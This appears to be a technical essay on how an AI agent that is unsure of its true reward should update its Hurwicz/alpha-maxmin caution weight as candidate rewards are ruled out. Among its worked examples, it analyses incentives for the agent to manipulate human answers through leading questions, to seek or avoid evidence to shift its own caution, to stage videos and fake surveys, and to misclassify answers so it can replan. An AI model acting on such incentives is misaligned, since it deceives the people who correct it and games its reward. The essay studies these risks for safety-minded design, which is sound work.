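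## Whether alpha should change as candidates are ruled out

Tests like these can help a designer choose an agent's initial alpha. As people then answer the agent's questions and correct its mistakes, some candidate rewards stop fitting the evidence. The designer has to decide whether alpha should stay fixed as the candidate set shrinks.

Rearranging the Hurwicz score makes the main argument for a fixed alpha easy to see:

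score = best value − α × (best value − worst value)

Alpha times the gap between a policy's best and worst values is the penalty subtracted from its best value. At α = 0.7, the penalty is 7 points for a gap of 10 and 1.4 points for a gap of 2. Removing a candidate can only lower the best value or raise the worst, so the gap never widens. When one candidate remains, every gap is zero and alpha has no effect. The penalty therefore tends to shrink as the agent learns, even if alpha stays fixed.

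In the happy-videos example, the effect of ruling out one candidate depends heavily on which one it is.

| Evidence rules out | Stage videos | Help and film | Keep to routine | Policy chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 − 10α | 7 − 4α | 4 | Stage below 1/2, Help from 1/2 to 3/4, Keep above |
| R3 | 10 − 10α | 7 − 4α | 4 | Same as before |
| R2 | 2 − 2α | 7 − 2α | 4 | Help at every alpha |
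| R1 | 10 − 8α | 5 − 2α | 4 | Stage below 3/4, Keep above |

Ruling out R3 changes nothing because R3 never supplies the worst or best value of Stage videos or Help and film. Ruling out R2 removes the only candidate that favours staging videos, so alpha no longer affects the choice. Ruling out R1 removes the main reason to help people. The gap for Stage videos shrinks only from 10 to 8, and an agent with α = 0.7 now stages videos, while one with α = 0.8 keeps to its routine. So alpha can still determine what the agent does after it has learned something important.

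The Hurwicz rule also ignores evidence that makes a candidate less likely without excluding it. The designer needs a threshold for dropping a candidate, such as the one set by Cohen and Hutter's beta, and the agent's behaviour can change abruptly when a candidate crosses it. At α = 0.7, the agent helps and films as long as R1 is in the set, however improbable R1 has become, and starts staging videos as soon as R1 is dropped.

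### A plan the agent does not keep

Suppose the agent can ask a person a question before it acts. If R1 is right, the answer will rule out R2, and if R2 is right, the answer will rule out R1. R3 is compatible with either answer. The agent can plan for each answer. If R2 is ruled out, helping and filming is the best policy under both R1 and R3, so the only difficult choice is what to do if R1 is ruled out.

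| Plan | R1 right | R2 right | R3 right, answer excludes R1 | R3 right, answer excludes R2 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stage if R1 goes, help if R2 goes | 7 | 10 | 2 | 5 | 10 − 8α |
| Keep if R1 goes, help if R2 goes | 7 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 7 − 3α |

When alpha is above 0.6, the agent plans to keep to its routine if the answer rules out R1. If the answer does rule out R1, staging videos now scores 10 − 8α and the routine scores 4, so the agent prefers to stage videos if alpha is below 0.75. For any alpha between 0.6 and 0.75, the agent therefore abandons its plan, even though the plan covered this answer. Economists call this *dynamic inconsistency*.

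The reversal happens because the agent stops counting what it would have earned under R1. Before the answer, planning to stage videos raises the plan's best value from 7 to 10 and lowers its worst from 4 to 2. After the answer, the agent can no longer earn the 7 points from helping under R1, so staging raises the best value from 4 to 10 and still lowers the worst by 2. Raising alpha above 3/4 after this answer restores the original plan.

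The reversal also affects whether the agent asks at all. At α = 0.7, its preferred plan scores 4.9, and helping and filming without asking scores 4.2, so the answer seems to be worth up to 0.7 points. If the agent foresees that it will stage videos once R1 is ruled out, asking scores only 4.4, a gain of 0.2. It would then refuse to ask if asking lowered its score by 0.3 points, even though it would ask if it expected to follow the plan. It would also give up as much as 0.5 points to have someone remove the option of staging videos.

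*Dynamically Consistent α-Maxmin Expected Utility* (Beissner, Lin and Riedel, 2017) gives a more extreme reversal, which someone could exploit. The decision-maker has α = 1/2 and faces two chance moves, each up or down. She knows only that every probability of moving up lies between 1/4 and 3/4. Prospect X pays 8 or 0 after a first move up, and 4 or 0 after a first move down. Prospect Y pays 4.1 after a first move up and 2.2 after a first move down.

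At first X scores 3.25 and Y scores 3.15. After a move up, X scores 4 and Y is worth 4.1. After a move down, X scores 2 and Y is worth 2.2. The decision-maker therefore prefers X at the start but will prefer Y after the first move, whichever way it goes. If she starts with Y, a trader could charge her 0.05 to swap it for X and another 0.05 to swap back after that move, so she would end up with Y again and 0.1 less.

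Her prior set is *rectangular*, meaning it allows every combination of an admissible probability for the first move with admissible probabilities for the second. Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider showed that rectangularity makes a fully pessimistic decision-maker consistent, and it does the same for a fully optimistic one. Beissner and colleagues show that it doesn't guarantee consistency for values of alpha in between.

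#### Working backwards

Their remedy is to work backwards. The decision-maker scores X after each possible first move, treats those scores as payoffs, and applies alpha to them again. X then scores 3 at the start, below Y's 3.15, so she chooses Y throughout.

This makes the overall alpha depend on the prospect, even though the rule uses the same alpha at every step. The expected payoff of X ranges from 1.25 to 5.25, so its score of 3 corresponds to an overall alpha of 0.5625, while Y's score still corresponds to 0.5.

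Working backwards also gives priority to the agent's later preferences. At α = 0.7, the happy-videos agent foresees a score of 4.4 if it stages videos after R1 is ruled out, and 5.6 if it helps after R2 is ruled out. Combining these gives 0.7 × 4.4 + 0.3 × 5.6 = 4.76, while the plan that keeps to the routine gets 4.48, so the agent plans from the start to stage videos. In effect, it applies an overall alpha of about 0.66 to the plan that stages videos and 0.84 to the plan that keeps to the routine. Working backwards therefore makes the agent consistent, but it doesn't produce the cautious plan the designer may have wanted.

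Removing ambiguity about which answer will come has a similar effect. *When is ambiguity attitude constant?* (Eichberger, Grant and Kelsey, 2012) considers alpha-maxmin preferences with a particular kind of prior set. If alpha isn't 1/2 and raising any single value always makes an option better, decision-makers with these preferences are consistent exactly when they have no ambiguity about which signal they will receive. Suppose the happy-videos agent knows that each answer has a probability of 1/2 but is otherwise entirely ignorant. A plan's score is then the average of its scores after the two answers, so the best choice after each answer is also part of the best plan. At α = 0.7, that plan includes staging videos if the answer rules out R1.

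### Reasons to influence the answer

An agent that scores its prospects after each answer may prefer one answer to the other. After losing R1, its best policy scores 10 − 8α, or 4 if alpha is above 3/4. After losing R2, its best policy scores 7 − 2α. When alpha is below 1/2, the agent scores higher after losing R1. At α = 0.4, the scores are 6.8 and 6.2, so an agent that wanted a high score later would give up to 0.6 points to get the person to rule out R1 rather than R2, perhaps by asking a leading question.

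When α is above 1/2, the incentive reverses. At α = 0.7, the agent scores 5.6 if R2 is ruled out and 4.4 if R1 is, so it has a reason to get R2 ruled out. That would lead it to help people, but the designer could no longer use the answer to find out which candidate is right. The two scores are equal only when α is 1/2.

Whether the agent acts on this incentive depends on how it evaluates manipulation. If it keeps using its current candidate set, a forced answer provides no evidence. Suppose an agent with α = 0.4 makes the person rule out R1 and then stages videos. Judged by all three candidates, this scores 6, because staging is still worth nothing if R1 is right, while letting the person answer honestly scores 6.8. At α = 0.7, forcing the person to rule out R2 scores 4.2, while an honest answer scores 4.4 even if the agent will later abandon its plan.

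An agent that judges its actions by its later scores has an incentive to manipulate the answers it gets about which reward is right. A designer could create such an agent by rewarding high scores calculated from the candidates left at the end of training. It is safer for the agent to evaluate any action that could affect an answer using the candidates it had before asking.

Changing alpha as the agent learns can create another incentive, because a lower alpha raises the score of every policy whose values differ between candidates. If alpha falls whenever the agent receives evidence, an agent that cares about later scores has a reason to collect easy evidence, whether or not it is useful. If alpha rises after surprises, the same agent has a reason to avoid situations that might surprise it.

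### Updating a set of priors

Under alpha-maxmin, alpha does not always matter less as candidates are ruled out. The usual way to update the set of priors is *prior-by-prior updating*, which applies Bayes' rule separately to each distribution in the set. This can widen the range of a policy's expected value.

The earlier prior set gives each of the three candidates a probability of at least 0.2. If evidence rules out R3 without favouring R1 or R2, the range for R1's probability changes from 0.2–0.6 to 0.25–0.75. The range of expected values widens from 4.2–5.8 to 4–6 for Help and film, and from 2.4–6.4 to 2.5–7.5 for Stage videos. Before, the agent helped and filmed at every α above 1/4, but now it does so only above 1/2. An agent with α = 0.4 therefore starts staging videos after learning that R3 is wrong. Under the Hurwicz rule, learning this would have changed nothing.

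With more candidates the effect can be much larger. Suppose there are ten, each with a probability of at least 0.06, which leaves 0.4 to distribute among them. If evidence excludes eight, either survivor may now have a probability anywhere from about 0.12 to 0.88, compared with 0.06 to 0.46 before. The range widens because the whole 0.4 might have belonged to either survivor, and 0.4 is large compared with the 0.06 that each was sure to have. The agent has fewer candidates to consider but is less sure how to divide probability between them. A designer therefore can't expect this agent's pessimism to wear off by itself until only one candidate remains.

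#### Two descriptions that come apart

Agents that make identical choices at first can also come to choose differently as they learn. An example by Frick and colleagues, translated into candidate rewards, takes the earlier two agents, which both valued a unit bet on R1 at 1/3, and adds a third candidate. The agent with α = 3/4 puts R1's probability between 1/6 and 5/6, and the agent with α = 1 puts it between 1/3 and 2/3. Both split the remaining probability equally between R2 and R3.

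Now evidence rules out R3. If R1 had probability p, Bayes' rule raises it to 2p/(1 + p). The first agent's range becomes 2/7 to 10/11, and the second's becomes 1/2 to 4/5. With α unchanged, a unit bet on R1 is worth

- 3/4 × 2/7 + 1/4 × 10/11 ≈ 0.44 to the agent with α = 3/4
- 0.50 to the agent with α = 1.

The agent with α = 3/4 would trade the bet for a sure 0.47, but the fully pessimistic agent would keep the bet. Their positions reverse for a bet on R2, which is worth about 0.25 to the agent with α = 3/4 and 0.20 to the other, so neither agent has become more cautious overall. Bayes' rule has changed their ranges by different amounts, so the difference in alpha no longer makes up for the difference in the prior sets.

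Some such pairs keep making the same choices after a candidate is ruled out. The happy-videos agent with α = 3/4 and a minimum probability of 0.2 made the same choices as an agent with α = 5/8 and a maximum probability of 0.8. If evidence fully excludes any one candidate without favouring either survivor, the first agent's range for each survivor becomes 1/4 to 3/4 and the second's becomes 0 to 1, but the two still make the same choices. In general, though, a designer can't tell from an agent's present choices alone how it will learn, so she has to specify which prior set it updates.

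#### What the updating theorem leaves open

Frick and colleagues solve this problem by including the agent's uncontroversial comparisons, which determine the set of priors. Their theorem on updating uses a version of security-potential dominance that links those comparisons, made before the evidence arrives, to forced choices made afterward.

Let E be the event that evidence rules out R3. For any policy and any sure value c, the combined option follows the policy if E happens and gives c otherwise. Policy A is more secure than policy B at E if, whenever B's combined option is uncontroversially at least as good as c, A's is too. A has more potential than B at E if, whenever c is uncontroversially at least as good as A's combined option, it is also uncontroversially at least as good as B's. If A is more secure and has more potential, the agent must weakly prefer A to B after learning that E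 happened.

These comparisons lead to Bayes' rule because the combined option gives c whenever E fails. For any prior, the combined option is at least as good as c exactly when the policy's expected value, given E, is at least c. The highest sure value that a policy uncontroversially matches is therefore its lowest expected value across the updated priors, and its potential is its highest expected value across them. If the agent's new ranking also satisfies the usual conditions, including certainty independence, the agent must follow alpha-maxmin over the updated set with some new weight, α_E.

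The theorem allows α_E to be any number from 0 to 1, whatever alpha was before. Frick and colleagues suggest that someone's attitude might be different after a surprising event than after an unsurprising one. The theorem requires every prior to give E a positive probability, so it doesn't directly cover a Hurwicz agent that allows every distribution. The natural equivalent for such an agent is to drop the excluded candidate and allow every distribution over the rest.

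A separate condition keeps alpha constant. If one policy's expected values range from m to M before the evidence, and another's have the same range afterwards, the agent must consider both policies equal to the same sure value. For example, if it values a range from 3 to 7 at 4.2 before an answer, it must do the same afterwards. A designer may disagree if the 7 comes from R1 before the answer and from a footage-counting reward afterwards, because she trusts those candidates differently. But she can express that difference in the prior set without changing alpha.

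In the same framework, dynamic inconsistency may reverse forced choices, but if changing a plan after some evidence would improve it under every prior, the change is still an improvement under every updated prior once the evidence arrives. An agent that asks for help whenever its priors rank the options differently would therefore take the contested choice to a person after R1 is ruled out, instead of abandoning its plan by itself.

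### Rules that reset alpha

Some updating rules change alpha automatically. Eichberger, Grant and Kelsey (2009), in *Comparing Three Ways to Update Choquet Beliefs*, compare three of them for the neo-additive model, with its reference distribution and degree of distrust δ. All three update the reference distribution by Bayes' rule. They differ in how they adjust the weights that the agent gives to the good and bad results of a bet:

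- The *optimistic rule* updates the weight on the good result in the same way as a probability, and gives the rest to the bad result.
- The *Dempster–Shafer rule* updates the weight on the bad result in that way, and gives the rest to the good result.
- *Generalised Bayesian updating* treats the two weights symmetrically.

When alpha is the weight on the worst value, the optimistic rule always sets it to 0, the Dempster–Shafer rule always sets it to 1, and generalised Bayesian updating leaves it unchanged. The happy-videos agent with a minimum probability of 0.2 has δ = 0.4. If it starts with α = 0.75 and evidence rules out R3, the rules give the following results.

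| Updating rule | New α | New δ | Stage videos | Help and film | Keep to routine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | 0 | 0.20 | 6.0 | 5.4 | 4 |
| Dempster–Shafer | 1 | 0.43 | 2.9 | 4.1 | 4 |
| Generalised Bayesian | 0.75 | 0.50 | 3.75 | 4.5 | 4 |

Under the optimistic rule, a fairly cautious agent starts staging videos because it has learned that people's reports of happiness are not the goal, even though that evidence doesn't support optimism. The Dempster–Shafer rule does less damage here, but the evidence doesn't support its jump to full pessimism either.

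Eichberger and colleagues prefer the generalised Bayesian rule because they think of alpha as a personal characteristic, like someone's attitude to risk. New information should change what people believe and how much they trust those beliefs, but not their character. For a designer, keeping alpha separate from beliefs is more a useful convention than a fact about the agent. If she chose alpha to reflect how much security matters, an answer about R3 gives her no reason to revise it. But evidence about the footage reward bears directly on her choice if she made it because she thought that reward was easy to exploit.

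Generalised Bayesian updating doesn't always preserve alpha outside the neo-additive model. Eichberger and colleagues (2012) prove that, with at least four states and prior sets that come from belief functions, only neo-additive preferences keep the same alpha after every possible event. Alpha can change because the rule updates the agent's values for bets, which already combine alpha with the priors. In Frick and colleagues' example, both agents value the bet on R1 at 0.50 and the bet on R2 at 0.20 after updating, so their choices no longer differ. To get these values from its updated prior set, the agent with α = 3/4 would need an alpha of about 0.66 for the first bet and about 0.83 for the second. An agent that stores alpha and its priors separately can avoid this by updating only the priors.

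None of these properties prevents dynamic inconsistency. In *Generalized neo-additive capacities and updating*, Eichberger, Grant and Lefort use three conditions on updating to characterise a family of preferences that includes the Hurwicz rule. One condition is that if a policy is worth a sure c after some evidence, then a plan to follow the policy if that evidence arrives and receive c otherwise should be worth c beforehand. The happy-videos agent meets this condition at α = 0.7. Staging videos is worth 4.4 after R1 is ruled out, and a plan to stage videos in that case and receive 4.4 otherwise is also worth 4.4. The agent still abandons its plan in the earlier example because the other answer gives it 5 or 7 points instead of a sure 4.4.

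### How people's caution changes

Human behaviour might offer guidance, but it is hard to say whether information changes people's alpha or their priors. Ellsberg's rule attributes the effect of extra information to the weight on the worst case, while Abdellaoui and colleagues' method attributes it to the prior set. If a designer has already narrowed the agent's prior set in response to new information, also lowering alpha would count that information twice.

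People also tend to be less averse to ambiguity when their baseline payoff is higher, according to an experiment by Aurélien Baillon and Laetitia Placido cited in *Preferences with changing ambiguity aversion* (Xue, 2017). Xue represents this with a weight on the worst case that depends on the option and falls when the same amount is added to all of an option's values. The experiment shows that one fixed alpha may describe people poorly even when they have learned nothing new. Because it varied what people stood to receive, it doesn't show how they respond when evidence rules out a possibility.

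Copying this pattern would cause trouble for an agent with several candidate rewards, because adding 5 to every value under every candidate would make the agent bolder, even though the change might reflect only where someone set the zero. An experimenter would also struggle to prove that alpha itself had changed because, as Xue shows, a larger set of priors with a suitably different weight for each option gives exactly the same values.

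### Choosing what to do with alpha

A designer could keep alpha constant, lower it as evidence arrives, raise it after surprises, or make the agent follow its original plan. The table uses the question whose answer rules out R1 or R2 and assumes the agent starts with α = 0.7.

| Approach | If R1 goes | If R2 goes | Starting alphas that lead the agent to abandon the cautious plan |
|---|---|---|---|
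| Constant alpha | Stages videos | Helps and films | 0.60 to 0.75 |
| Alpha falls by 0.1 after either answer | Stages videos | Helps and films | 0.60 to 0.85 |
| Alpha rises by 0.1 after losing R1 | Keeps to routine | Helps and films | 0.60 to 0.65 |
| Original plan | Keeps to routine | Helps and films | None |

#### Keeping it constant

A constant alpha is the simplest choice and gives the agent no reason to seek or avoid evidence to influence its own pessimism. It works well when the designer can defend alpha as a trade-off between security and potential that does not depend on the particular candidates.

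In the happy-videos example, the designer chose an alpha between 1/2 and 3/4 so that the agent would help and film, but any constant alpha in that interval makes the agent stage videos once R1 is ruled out. If alpha is below 0.6, the agent plans to do this, and if alpha is above 0.6, it does this even though it had planned not to. Staging is defensible if R1 is wrong, since it is then worth 10 or 2, depending on which remaining candidate is right, and the routine is worth 4. But if the person misunderstood the question and R1 was right, the agent gets 0 instead of 4.

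Allowing for a small chance of such mistakes makes little difference unless the possible harm is large. If R1 may still have a probability of up to 10% and the agent knows nothing else about the candidates, the expected value of staging videos ranges from 1.8 to 10. The α at which the agent switches from staging to its routine then falls only from 0.75 to about 0.73. If staging would be worth −20 under R1, the same 10% lowers the switch point to about 0.59, and an agent with α = 0.7 keeps to its routine. The designer should therefore use the prior set to record doubts about the evidence, so that the size of the possible harm can affect the decision.

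#### Lowering it with evidence

Ruling out candidates already narrows the gaps under the Hurwicz rule, so lowering alpha as well reduces caution twice, even though an agent that has learned a lot seems to need less caution. Suppose alpha starts at 0.8 and falls to 0.7 when any candidate is ruled out. After losing R2, the agent helps and films with either alpha. After losing R3, it keeps to its routine at 0.8 but helps and films at 0.7, which the designer would prefer. After losing R1, it stages videos at 0.7 but not at 0.8. The schedule lowers alpha by the same amount in all three cases because it depends only on the number of candidates.

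Duplicates make this worse because, if the set contains R2 and a near-copy of it, one answer about footage removes both and lowers alpha twice. A schedule based on how much the evidence narrows each policy's range would avoid this, but the score already uses that range.

A better reason to lower alpha is that the original argument for its value no longer applies. With all three candidates, guaranteeing a floor of 1 under the intended reward required an alpha of at least 2/3. If R2 is ruled out, the highest value falls from 10 to 7 and Help and film guarantees 5, compared with the routine's 4, so an alpha of 1/3 is enough. If R1 is ruled out instead, the highest value is still 10 and the guarantee is still 4, so alpha must still be at least 2/3. Recalculating alpha this way takes account of which candidate was ruled out, but the floor of 1 still depends on the intended reward being among those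 left.

#### Raising it after surprises

The intended reward may be missing from the candidates if none of them predicted the evidence well, or if the evidence rules out the one the designer considered most probable. Raising alpha from 0.7 to 0.8 when R1 is ruled out keeps the happy-videos agent from staging videos, since R2 and R3 assign different values to doing so. Frick and colleagues' theorem permits such a change, but a designer needs some measure of how surprising the evidence is, and the Hurwicz rule has no probabilities from which to calculate one.

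The neo-additive model already responds to surprise with a fixed alpha. Under generalised Bayesian updating, distrust rises from δ to

δ / [(1 − δ) × (reference probability of the evidence) + δ]

If distrust δ starts at 0.4, evidence that had probability 2/3 under the reference distribution raises it to 0.5, and evidence that had probability 1/10 raises it to about 0.87. The agent then gives its reference distribution much less weight. This usually makes it more cautious if alpha is high, but if alpha is low, it gives more weight to best values and may become bolder after a surprise, which is the opposite of what the designer wants.

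Neither a higher alpha nor greater distrust restores a missing reward. The earlier option of staging videos and faking the surveys is worth 8 under R2 and R3 but nothing under R1. Once the agent rules out R1, the option's best and worst values are both 8, so it scores 8 even under full pessimism and the agent chooses it. Adding a candidate under which the routine is worth 4 and every other policy is worth 0 would prevent this. At α = 0.7, staging videos would then score 3 and the option with faked surveys 2.4, so the agent would keep to its routine.

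An agent with that candidate always in its set would have trouble leaving its routine, much as it did with the candidate that rewarded leaving people undisturbed. The designer could wait for a surprise before adding it, and have the agent keep it until someone works out what the evidence means. Unlike a higher alpha, the candidate would make the agent distrust unfamiliar policies even when the surviving candidates agree about them.

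#### Committing to the original plan

The agent can apply the rule once, scoring policies that cover every possible answer against the original candidate set, and never recalculate. At α = 0.7, it plans to keep to the routine if R1 is ruled out and to help if R2 is ruled out. It can't abandon this plan later, and it has no reason to manipulate the answer to raise its later score.

The committed agent keeps to its routine after ruling out R1 because helping would have been worth 7 if R1 had been right. Critics would say that a possibility the agent has excluded shouldn't affect its choice. A designer who doubts the exclusion may welcome the result, but that doubt isn't why the plan stays cautious. At α = 0.55, the original plan is to stage videos after ruling out R1, and committing to it only ensures that the agent does so.

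Commitment also leaves some choices undetermined. When alpha is below 0.6, the agent plans to stage videos if R1 is ruled out, so the plan's best and worst values are 10 and 2. What the agent does if R2 is ruled out affects the plan's score only if it produces a value outside that range. Helping and keeping to the routine in that case therefore give the plan the same score, even though helping is better under both surviving candidates. The agent can discard the dominated plan here, but in other cases neither plan will dominate. It would then need a further rule, such as applying the Hurwicz score to the surviving candidates to choose among plans that tied at the start.

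The original plan covers only the candidates, answers and options that the designer anticipated, so the agent has to plan again if someone describes a new candidate or a new policy becomes available. The designer can allow this and still prevent the agent from reconsidering after answers it expected. She would have to decide in advance what counts as unexpected, and an agent that preferred its later choices would have a reason to classify ordinary answers as unexpected. A person could classify the answers instead, though the agent could still influence the information that person receives.
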